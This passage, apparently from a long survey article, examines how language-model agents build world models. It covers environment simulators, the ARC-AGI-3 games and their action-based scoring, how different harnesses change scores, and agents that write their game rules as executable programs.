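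The model learned from fine-tuning how actions change the environment, and it took each house's layout from the description at the start of the prompt. Agents succeeded about as often inside the simulation as in the real environment, even with new layouts and new types of room, so the model had not merely memorized particular houses.

The Qwen team has applied the same approach to computer systems. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, it trained models on more than 10 million recorded runs in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. The prompt can specify, for example, that a computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, and the model has to predict that installing a large package will fail. The team reports that its models predict responses better than frontier models on a benchmark it built.

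### How errors build up

Small errors add up in a simulation as they do in a long plan. If each prediction is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the share of n-step runs without any error is

pⁿ

At 98% accuracy per step, only about 36% of 50-step runs are free of error (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 77%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's best figure in the table, about 7% of runs would be free of error after just ten steps. A simulator needs about 99.8% accuracy per step to keep 90% of 50-step runs free of error.

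Real errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more runs are error-free than the formula predicts, since it assumes that errors are independent. An error can also cause others, because the next prediction starts from a false state. This adds errors to runs that already have one, without changing the number of error-free runs.

A plan can survive errors in the simulator, however. Li and colleagues had agents complete whole tasks inside the fine-tuned Qwen simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by that of agents acting in the real environment from the start. The ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science, 0.92 for text adventures and 0.67 for the shop. By the formula, 98.6% accuracy per step, as in the science tasks, would leave only about half of 50-step runs free of error. The science ratio of 0.91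 suggests that many errors concerned details the plan did not depend on.

The training data came from GPT-4o's runs, and the ratio was lower for agents that behaved differently. For the weaker GPT-4o mini, it was only 0.70 in the science tasks. In a smaller experiment, training on runs from four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. The shop was also hard to simulate because a simulator can't predict which products a search will return. Supplying real search results at the start raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

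An imperfect simulator can still prevent serious mistakes. In the shop, checking out ends the task and can't be undone, so the agents simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65%. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to fifty.

### Prediction with stated rules and with feedback

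A model can also simulate an environment from rules in its prompt, without fine-tuning on that environment. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six small worlds that keep changing by fixed rules even when the model does nothing. The prompt either states the rules explicitly or describes them only in general terms. In one mode, the model predicts what happens over successive stretches of time and gets no feedback on its accuracy. In the other, it controls a character and is given the true result after each prediction.

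The F1 score is 1 if the model lists exactly the facts that change, with their correct new values. Missing a change or inventing one lowers the score.

| Model | Rules stated, no feedback | Rules described, no feedback | Rules described, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
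| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The sharp drop in the middle column is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because a prompt that says only that fires burn wood doesn't give enough information to work out how many logs will be left after six hours. The models were much better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50) than at predicting the resulting values.

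When the models had the stated rules throughout but no feedback, their average score fell from 0.68 at the start of a run to 0.44 at the end. With feedback but only the general descriptions, it fell from 0.43 to 0.39. An agent that observes the result of every action can therefore manage with a poor transition rule, because each observation corrects the last error. An agent planning far ahead gets no such correction. When the models had to predict the state 48 time units ahead, they averaged about 0.15, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 0.23.

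There were only six worlds, some models ran only once in each setting, and most of the models were the smaller, faster versions that companies offer. The strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

Chen and colleagues also had models run a world. A story arrives in installments, and the model has to record every event and its consequences, including steps the story leaves out. If a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard opens the gate, the model must also record that the courier handed over the card. A model that skips this step may still record the gate as open, but its record will show the courier holding the card when the next visitor arrives. The models got 68% of the cause-and-effect relations right on average when the prompt supplied the objects and rules, and 36% when it supplied only a map and they had to create the rest. These figures depend partly on another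 language model, which matched the recorded events to a checklist.

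## Working out unknown rules by acting: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small hand-made games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of colored squares and has to find out what the squares represent, what the controls do and what counts as winning. Unlike even the vaguest prompt in *World Agent*, the games give no general description of the rules, and unlike a text adventure, they don't tell the player in plain English what each command did.

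The same foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop started, also runs the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each of those puzzles includes worked examples of the rule that the solver has to infer. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to act to get evidence of the rules.

### The games and the people who tested them

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. After each action, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, or a short series of grids if something moved. The controls are at most five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, and each game uses only some of them. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have 183 levels in all, about seven each.

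A language model gets each grid as text, so it has to work out which cells touch, as with the drawn mazes. The official prompt adds little beyond the statement that this is a game and the goal is to win.

The designers tried to exclude anything a model could bring from training. The games contain no letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", or pictures of familiar things like keys. This makes them a stricter test than the six rooms. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures that pursue goals. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

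Random play seldom wins a level. The designers wanted a random player to win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed better odds in the tutorials. On the first level of the game ls20, a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning.

The ARC Prize Foundation tests companies' models on 55 hidden games and keeps another 55 for an open competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules. Scores on the public games are easy to inflate, and the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recordings of human players.

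Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people finished. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

### Scoring by actions

The score compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number people used on their first try. For one level, the formula is

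S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished the level by the number of actions they took. It then takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. The 1.15 limits the reward for beating people, for example by finding a two-action trick. (The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, although the formula as printed would allow 132%.)

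Suppose people needed 40 actions to finish a level and the agent takes 60. The agent's score for the level is the square of 40/60, or 44%. With 80 actions it would score 25%. ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the human count, which is 200 actions here, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. An agent that finishes the first three levels with scores of 100%, 44% and 25%, then gets stuck, scores

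(1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.44 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 17.5%

for the game. The final score is the average over all games. A score of 17.5% can therefore go to an agent that finished more than half of the levels.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model can reason for as long as it likes between moves, so an agent scores better if it chooses its experiments well and works out a plan before carrying it out. The human baseline includes the actions people took to explore on their first try.

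### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. An agent that finished only the tutorial of a seven-level game, at human speed, would get 1/28 of the credit, or 3.6%. The models were therefore failing most of the tutorials or finishing them very slowly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the next two models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the hidden games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's staff wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with each model's written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three patterns.

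The most common failure was to notice what an action did without forming a general rule. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner by turning a container to face the right way and then dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 had noted by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never connected these facts with each other or with the pattern, and it scored zero. This is like a traveler in the six rooms noticing that the key can be picked up and that the door is locked, without connecting the two.

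The second pattern was mistaking the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a falling-sand game and for Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colors. It mistook ls20 for the arcade game Breakout. Across the runs, the models also brought up Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others, then wasted actions testing those games' rules. Unlike Blocksworld before renaming, these games used no familiar names, but the models supplied some themselves.

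In the third pattern, a model won a level with a wrong theory of the game. The game ka59 starts with two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking the targets to "fill" them. It never recovered and scored 2.04% on the game. The first level alone would have looked like evidence that Opus understood the game. The second level kept the rules but made the old plan useless, much like moving the goal in the six rooms.

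A correct theory was not always enough either. In ar25, Opus correctly inferred that movements were mirrored and cleared the first level. On the second, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then started inventing rules about punching holes.

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on one explanation and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more explanations, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect, then went on to suggest Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Some of this contrast may come from how GPT-5.5 was tested. Its ordinary runs don't return its reasoning, so ARC Prize analyzed the model in a separate mode that draws out more explicit descriptions of how it interprets the game. That mode could easily lead it to list more possibilities.

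*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how well models perceive the grids, not on how well they plan. That is plausible, since a model that can't tell which cells form an object can't learn how the object moves. The foundation disagrees, and cites a harness from Duke University that lets a model run Python code on its own history. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but stayed at 0% on the game bp35. The tr87 result shows that the text format doesn't make the games impossible, but not that the model could read the grid unaided, because code can also find the objects, for instance by grouping neighboring cells of the same color.

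### What the model could remember between moves

A better test came from OpenAI in July. Its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, although it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness.

The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to interpret the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, Sol could see at most about 42 grids. It could therefore lose what it had learned about a key in the tutorial a level or two later.

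OpenAI switched both settings to the ones it uses in its own products. The model's reasoning stayed in the conversation, and when the conversation grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. OpenAI calls this compaction.

| | Official harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier turns | discarded after each action | kept |
| History beyond the limit | oldest messages dropped | summarized |
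| Sol's score on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The score nearly tripled, and Sol wrote only about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to start over before every move. For comparison, OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. In the game OpenAI chose for its demonstration video, Sol finished all six levels with the new settings, whereas no frontier model had got past the first level under the official harness.

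Sol had the same weights and read the same grids as text in both conditions, so neither poor perception nor an inability to infer rules can explain the lower score. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The result suggests that the harness may also have contributed to a failure ARC Prize found in GPT-5.5, which tended to name the right idea and then reopen the question. One would expect this from a model that keeps losing its own conclusions. Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59 is harder to explain by forgetting, because the model carried its wrong theory into the second level.

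The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The comparison is misleading because Sol's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the harder hidden ones. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Chollet told the outlet that letting each company choose its own settings creates "a potential parity issue". He found this acceptable if reports made the settings and costs clear.

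### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize adopted much the same approach itself. Its leaderboard now uses two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines by what they preserve. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these scores for Astra on the hidden games, at each setting for how much reasoning it writes:

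| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly mattered with the adapter, but it changed the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness. This is probably because a model that keeps its conclusions has to work out each rule only once, while a model that loses them has to work them out again on every turn, which takes more reasoning.

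Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the table under the Standard harness with reasoning off as with it set to "low". The official prompt in the technical paper may explain this. According to the prompt, the model's "entire reply will be carried to the next turn". With private reasoning off, Astra may have reasoned in its replies, which the harness kept. At the "low" setting, it would have reasoned privately, and the harness would not have kept that reasoning. This is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's account of Sol.

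The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning is only part of the adapter's benefit. With reasoning set to "none", there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. Its handling of long histories must account for much of that gain. Because Astra could still write between moves, the 96.7% doesn't show how far ahead it can plan within a forward pass. Its apparent use of recurrent depth might extend that range.

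*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect result to the software. That is fair for the last 37 points, but the adapter contains no rules, hints or tools for the games, and keeps only what the model has seen, thought or written. Even with the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol had in July. The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, since those who took the test remembered their own thoughts between moves. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because it treats all their models alike.

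With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they have grasped its rules, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected them to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. Frontier models are still expensive to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted.

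Part of the jump since July may come from practice. The technical paper warns that companies could train models on large numbers of artificial games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Something similar seems to have happened with the older puzzles. During a test on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colors in its reasoning, although its prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra practiced on such games. If it did, it still had to apply what it learned to hidden games with unfamiliar rules, which goes well beyond recall, but the general format would have been less new to Astra than to the human testers.

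### Scores at the end of 2026

Other companies' models soon caught up. The table combines scores from the technical paper, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
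| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to score 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points when the models have only their own notes. Fable may be better at deciding what it will need to know later, though the scores alone can't establish that.

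Many smaller models still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, including some that do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, nearly matches Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% against 83.9%) but scores 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, where Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%. Some of this gap may come from differences in harness, which ARC Prize's list doesn't give for each score. Still, it suggests that inferring a rule from examples chosen by someone else is a different ability from finding one by experiment. *Theory of Space* showed the same difference, as GPT-5.2's picture of the rooms was worse when it had to explore them itself.

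The open competition shows how far a smaller model can get with good record-keeping. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but no one won the $700,000 grand prize. The team had won the first interim prize in June with "The Duck", which ARC Prize describes as a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card, with nine hours for the whole test. The agent proposes a rule, tests it with a short batch of actions, and saves the result in files that remain available when its context fills up. The files contain confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out, and scripts it can reuse. Frieder did not train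 the model on the test games, so everything it learned about a particular game was in its context or its files. The list of rejected hypotheses addresses a weakness that ARC Prize saw in GPT-5.5, which kept returning to explanations without good reason.

Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so we can't tell how much the files contributed. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program.

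### Rules in Astra's own shorthand

Under the Standard harness, Astra's notes are its memory, and anyone can read them. ARC Prize observed that Astra used them to write compact symbolic rules and plans, in a shorthand that it made up for each game. Other models had done something similar, but Astra's notes were more precise and packed in more information. These are the published examples:

| Game | Note | What it records |
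|---|---|---|
| s5i5 | `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The level, which way the hub points, and the lengths of moving parts |
| s5i5 | `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click for each operation |
| s5i5 | `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan, as changes to two parts in a fixed order |
| wa30 | `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The turn, and the player's position, load and direction |

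The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 are colors, which Astra uses as names for the parts. Apparently, `14+` means "make the color-14 part longer", and clicking at column 59, row 11 (or column 11, row 59) does this. Astra has reduced a grid of 4,096 cells to the few facts that matter, much as LaValle advises for defining a state.

Together, the notes for s5i5 cover a state, a set of actions and a plan. A list of controls alone would be weak evidence of a world model, because Opus 4.7 also knew what individual keys did in cd82. The third note is stronger evidence, because deciding that one part should extend to 3 before another retracts to 2 requires predicting arrangements that are not yet on the screen. A written representation of the game that supports such predictions is a world model in the sense used here, and it would rank well above a look-up table on Andreas's scale.

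The notes are weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, which is what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition concerns. A model could write a clear description while choosing its moves in some other way. It would help to swap the coordinates of two controls in a note and see whether Astra then clicks in the wrong place, but ARC Prize reports no such test.

The notes are also an incomplete record of what Astra works out. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its notes and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its private reasoning and a summary of the history. The near-perfect runs depended partly on reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read, so we can learn less about those runs from the readable examples.

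Astra's play is better evidence of a world model than its notes are. A player that only repeated transitions it had already seen could not finish new levels in half the actions people need, and luck like Opus 4.7's in ka59 could not last through every level of 55 hidden games. Because later levels use known rules in new layouts, success on them also comes close to what Lepori and colleagues mean by a deployable representation. However, the designers meant each level to build on the ones before it, so players probably seldom have to give up a rule that used to be true, as they would if the door to Zin stopped needing a key.

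### Marcus on robustness

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need symbolic world models. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds and uses them. But he called the robustness of this ability "THE key question". He expected many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world, and better results where a computer can check the answer. He labeled his whole reaction very tentative and regretted that outsiders know so little about how Astra works.

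He is partly right to claim vindication. Astra does write explicit symbols and rules, and they seem to help it. But a neural network wrote them as ordinary text, so they aren't evidence of the separate symbolic component that many supporters of this approach have proposed.

The later scores resolve only a small part of his question about robustness. Models from Google and Anthropic also score above 97%, so the ability isn't unique to Astra, but all of these scores come from one family of games. ARC Prize notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently). The games may hide some facts, but they are otherwise as orderly as the six rooms. In a company's computer system, other people change things while the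 agent is thinking, and the same command can work one day and fail the next.

The gap between the two harnesses also measures robustness. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points when the software around it stops preserving its reasoning, even though the games and their rules stay the same. An agent at work could similarly lose track of how a system works if its harness trims the history to save money. The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether models can invent new ideas, a different question from the one Marcus asked.

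## World models written outside the network

Astra's notes recorded what each control did, but Astra still had to work out what would follow from a series of actions. If the world model is written in a form that a computer can run, an ordinary search program can predict the results instead. It can compare thousands of plans without acting in the real environment.

### The language model as simulator

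RAP, a method from 2023, searches systematically but leaves the transition rule inside the language model. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models ...?*, describes it as using one model both to reason about actions and to predict their results. Monte Carlo tree search organizes the predictions. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Start at the current state and follow the tree, picking an action at each state.
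2. At a state with an untried action, try it and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. Estimate the value of the new state, for instance by playing on at random.
4. Update the average result of every action along the way.

A common rule for the first step, called UCT, picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of taking a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits that tried a. The constant c sets how much the search favors actions it has rarely tried. Suppose a search of the six rooms has tried Wug 90 times from Dax, with an average result of 0.7, and Lorp 10 times, with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, Wug gets 0.7 + 0.23 = 0.93 and Lorp gets 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18. The search therefore tries Lorp next, although its average is lower. Trying such actions matters in a world where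 the right first move leads away from the goal.

RAP's weakness is that the language model has to predict every simulated step. Choosing one action with a thousand seven-step simulations takes 7,000 predictions. If each prediction is correct 98% of the time, about 13% of the simulations contain an error.

### Translation for a classical planner

LLM+P, also from 2023, takes the prediction away from the language model. The model translates the description into PDDL, the planning language used for Blocksworld, and a classical planner finds the plan. For the six rooms, the model's translation might begin like this:

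```
(:init (at dax) (key-in lorp) (locked fep zin)
       (joined dax wug) (joined wug fep) ...)
(:goal (at zin))
```

The planner makes no mistakes in applying the rules, so any error comes from the translation. If the model omits the fact that the door is locked, the planner will return a three-action plan that goes straight to Zin, and the user will get no warning. LLM+P also needs, as Rodionov notes, a ready-made domain file that specifies what each action requires and does, so the method can't help an agent that has to discover the rules.

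### Writing the rules as a program

A model that can write code can produce the transition rule itself, then correct it as evidence comes in. Suppose an agent in the six rooms knows the layout and has seen the key in Lorp, but nobody has told it that the door is locked. Its first program treats the door as one more passage:

```
links = Tiv–Lorp, Lorp–Dax, Dax–Wug, Wug–Fep, Fep–Zin

step(room, has_key, action):
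    if action is "go to X" and room–X is in links:
        room = X
    if action is "take key" and room is Lorp:
        has_key = true
    return room, has_key
```

A breadth-first search that calls `step` finds a plan of three actions. The agent carries it out and compares each result with the program's prediction:

| Action | Predicted room | Observed room |
|---|---|---|
| go to Wug | Wug | Wug |
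| go to Fep | Fep | Fep |
| go to Zin | Zin | Fep |

The third prediction fails. No change to the list of links would express what the agent now suspects, so it adds a fact to the state, `locked`, which starts as true:

```
step(room, has_key, locked, action):
    if action is "go to X" and room–X is in links:
        if room–X is not Fep–Zin, or not locked:
            room = X
    if action is "take key" and room is Lorp:
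        has_key = true
    if action is "unlock" and room is Fep and has_key:
        locked = false
    return room, has_key, locked
```

Before using the new program, the agent replays all three recorded actions in it. The program now predicts all three results correctly. The agent then searches again from Fep and finds a nine-action plan: go back to Lorp for the key, return to Fep, unlock, and enter Zin. The whole run takes twelve actions, five more than the shortest plan.

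Passing the replay doesn't prove the program correct. The same three records would fit a program in which the door is really a wall, or one in which `unlock` works without a key. The agent could test the second possibility immediately by trying `unlock` without the key. If the door opens, the task takes two actions instead of nine, and if it doesn't, the task takes ten. If p is the probability that no key is needed, trying first takes fewer actions on average when 2p + 10(1 − p) < 9, or p > 1/8. An agent that knows what keys are usually for would put p below 1/8 and fetch the key. The program can't supply that estimate, so the language model's general knowledge still matters.

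*OPINE-World* (2026), an agent for ARC-AGI-3, divides its programs in much the same way. The state holds facts that actions can change, such as a player's position or whether a door is locked. Walls and the key shape that a door accepts stay fixed for the level, as `links` does here.

### Ten board and card games

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such programs play when the rules are given in plain language. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules of a game and five records of random play, and wrote a program with functions for the legal moves, their effects and the score. The researchers turned every recorded move into an automatic test. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and revised the program, until all tests passed or it reached its limit on calls.

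Before each move, a tree search ran 1,000 simulations on the finished program, with no further input from Gemini. Its opponents were a player that moved at random, the same kind of search running on the game's real code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned about each position and chose a move directly.

Players can see the full state of the game in five of the games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, and new variants of tic-tac-toe and chess. In 100 matches per pairing, the written program with search beat Gemini in all five and played about as well as search with the real code. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced part of this result. In its Connect Four matches, programs with search won 29 games to 1 against the language model that had written them.

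The other five games hide cards or other information. For these, the model also had to write a function that guesses what is hidden. The table shows how the programs did on test games that the model had not used when writing them.

| Game | New game? | Calls to the model | Predictions correct | Guesses that fit what the player saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | no | 4.4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto | yes | 6 | 100% | 98.6% |
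| Bargaining | no | 23 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of war | yes | 144 | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | no | 500 | 74.6% | 53.8% |

Recall can't account for Gemini's good programs. Lehrach's group invented Quadranto, so Gemini could not have seen code for it, yet it needed only six calls on average to program the game. Gemini failed on gin rummy, a famous game whose scoring has several stages that depend on each other. Complicated rules evidently caused more trouble than unfamiliar ones.

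The programs beat or matched Gemini in all of these five games except Hand of war. The gin rummy result is weak evidence of the programs' skill, because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

Gemini wrote down the rules of Connect Four without error but lost to a search that used only those rules. This is strong evidence that its weakness was in looking ahead. But the search ran 1,000 simulations per move, and Gemini was not allowed to write code during play, which a current agent would probably do.

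### Schema

ARC-AGI-3 is harder because nobody supplies the rules. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues announced that their Schema harness had scored 98.98% on the 25 public games without changing the models' weights. That figure slightly overstated the method's performance, because Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first, the stronger Claude Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the better score counted. In the September paper, *Schema*, Fable 5 alone scored 99.2%.

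The harness follows the same loop as the six-room example. The agent writes a program P that takes its own stored state z, the current observation o and an action a, and returns a prediction and a new stored state:

(ô′, z′) = P(z, o, a)

Some tools in the harness replay the full history through the program P and list every mismatch. Others search for plans inside P, using breadth-first search, several alternatives, or the agent's own procedure. When the agent commits to a plan, the harness carries it out one action at a time and abandons the rest as soon as a prediction is wrong. In one level of ls20, for example, P predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue because the agent had left out of P a square that changes the key's color.

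The companies' own coding harnesses are a strong baseline in the next table because they already let a model write and run code and keep notes.

| Model | Company's coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

All these scores are for public games. Both columns use the same model, so anything it may have learned about the games in training can't explain the difference in scores. The designers could still have fitted their harness to these games, so results on other games are useful. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules and few lives, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 without it, so more reasoning apparently made up for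 most of what the harness supplied.

Zeng's group also removed parts of Schema, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games in which people needed the most actions.

| Version | Score | An effect in one game |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% | |
| Rules in prose, not code | 58.8% | One level took 1,219 actions instead of 279 |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% | A revision cut agreement with past observations from 97.7% to 65.2% |
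| No search tools | 59.2% | One level took 233 actions instead of 65 |
| No checking while acting | 52.4% | The agent continued for 42 actions after a wrong prediction and ran out of energy |

Without replay, Opus with a program scored only 3.5 points higher than Opus with prose, and without checking while acting it scored 6.4 points lower. Much of code's advantage therefore seems to come from a computer's ability to test it.

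### Agents that do without a permanent program

Rodionov reached a less favorable conclusion about code. He compared four versions of an agent on the same public games. The first kept its understanding in text. The second had to maintain a program, the third had to maintain a program and was regularly reminded to simplify it, and the fourth had to maintain a program that combined simplification with exact replay of past observations. All four could run Python at any time.

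With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the version that only had to maintain a program. The version with replay came first at every setting with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes narrowly, but it used far more resources. Switching to a better model or more reasoning often helped more than any of these requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version finished every level using 41% fewer actions than people, so Sol clearly didn't need a permanent simulator. Each version played each game only once in the main study, so small differences mean little.

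The self-reported scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also suggest that writing a program does not guarantee success. DreamTeam, a group of six cooperating agents with an executable world model, scored 38.1% in May for $18,000. Rodionov's earlier program-writing agent scored 99.0% in July for $400.

Tufa Labs left even more to the model. Its agent, The Duck, ran on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, which read the game through Python variables and wrote short programs as it played. It could also look at a picture of the board or zoom in on part of it. When the conversation grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-built tools hurt the model, which did better when it could improvise. The team credited its gains to images and better base models.

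ARC Prize gives no figures for the harm, so this is a practitioner's observation rather than a controlled result. The harm is plausible, though, because a tool that picks out objects relies on its designer's assumptions about what counts as an object, and some ARC-AGI-3 games violate such assumptions. Schema's tools are also hand-built, but they only replay, search and compare, leaving the model to decide what the program should describe.

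In practice, world models written as text are not clearly separate from those written as programs. An agent with only text notes and a Python prompt can build a small simulator, use it once and discard it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, about 29 per game.

### Who does the modeling and who does the planning

Skeptics of these results compare the method to running a chess engine on the side. They argue that the language model only fills in the rules, and that a breadth-first search then finds the plan, no matter who supplied the program. The experiments support them on planning. The language model was not running during Lehrach's matches. In the ls20 level that took 233 actions, Opus had a program that passed all 252 checks, but it still planned badly without the search tools.

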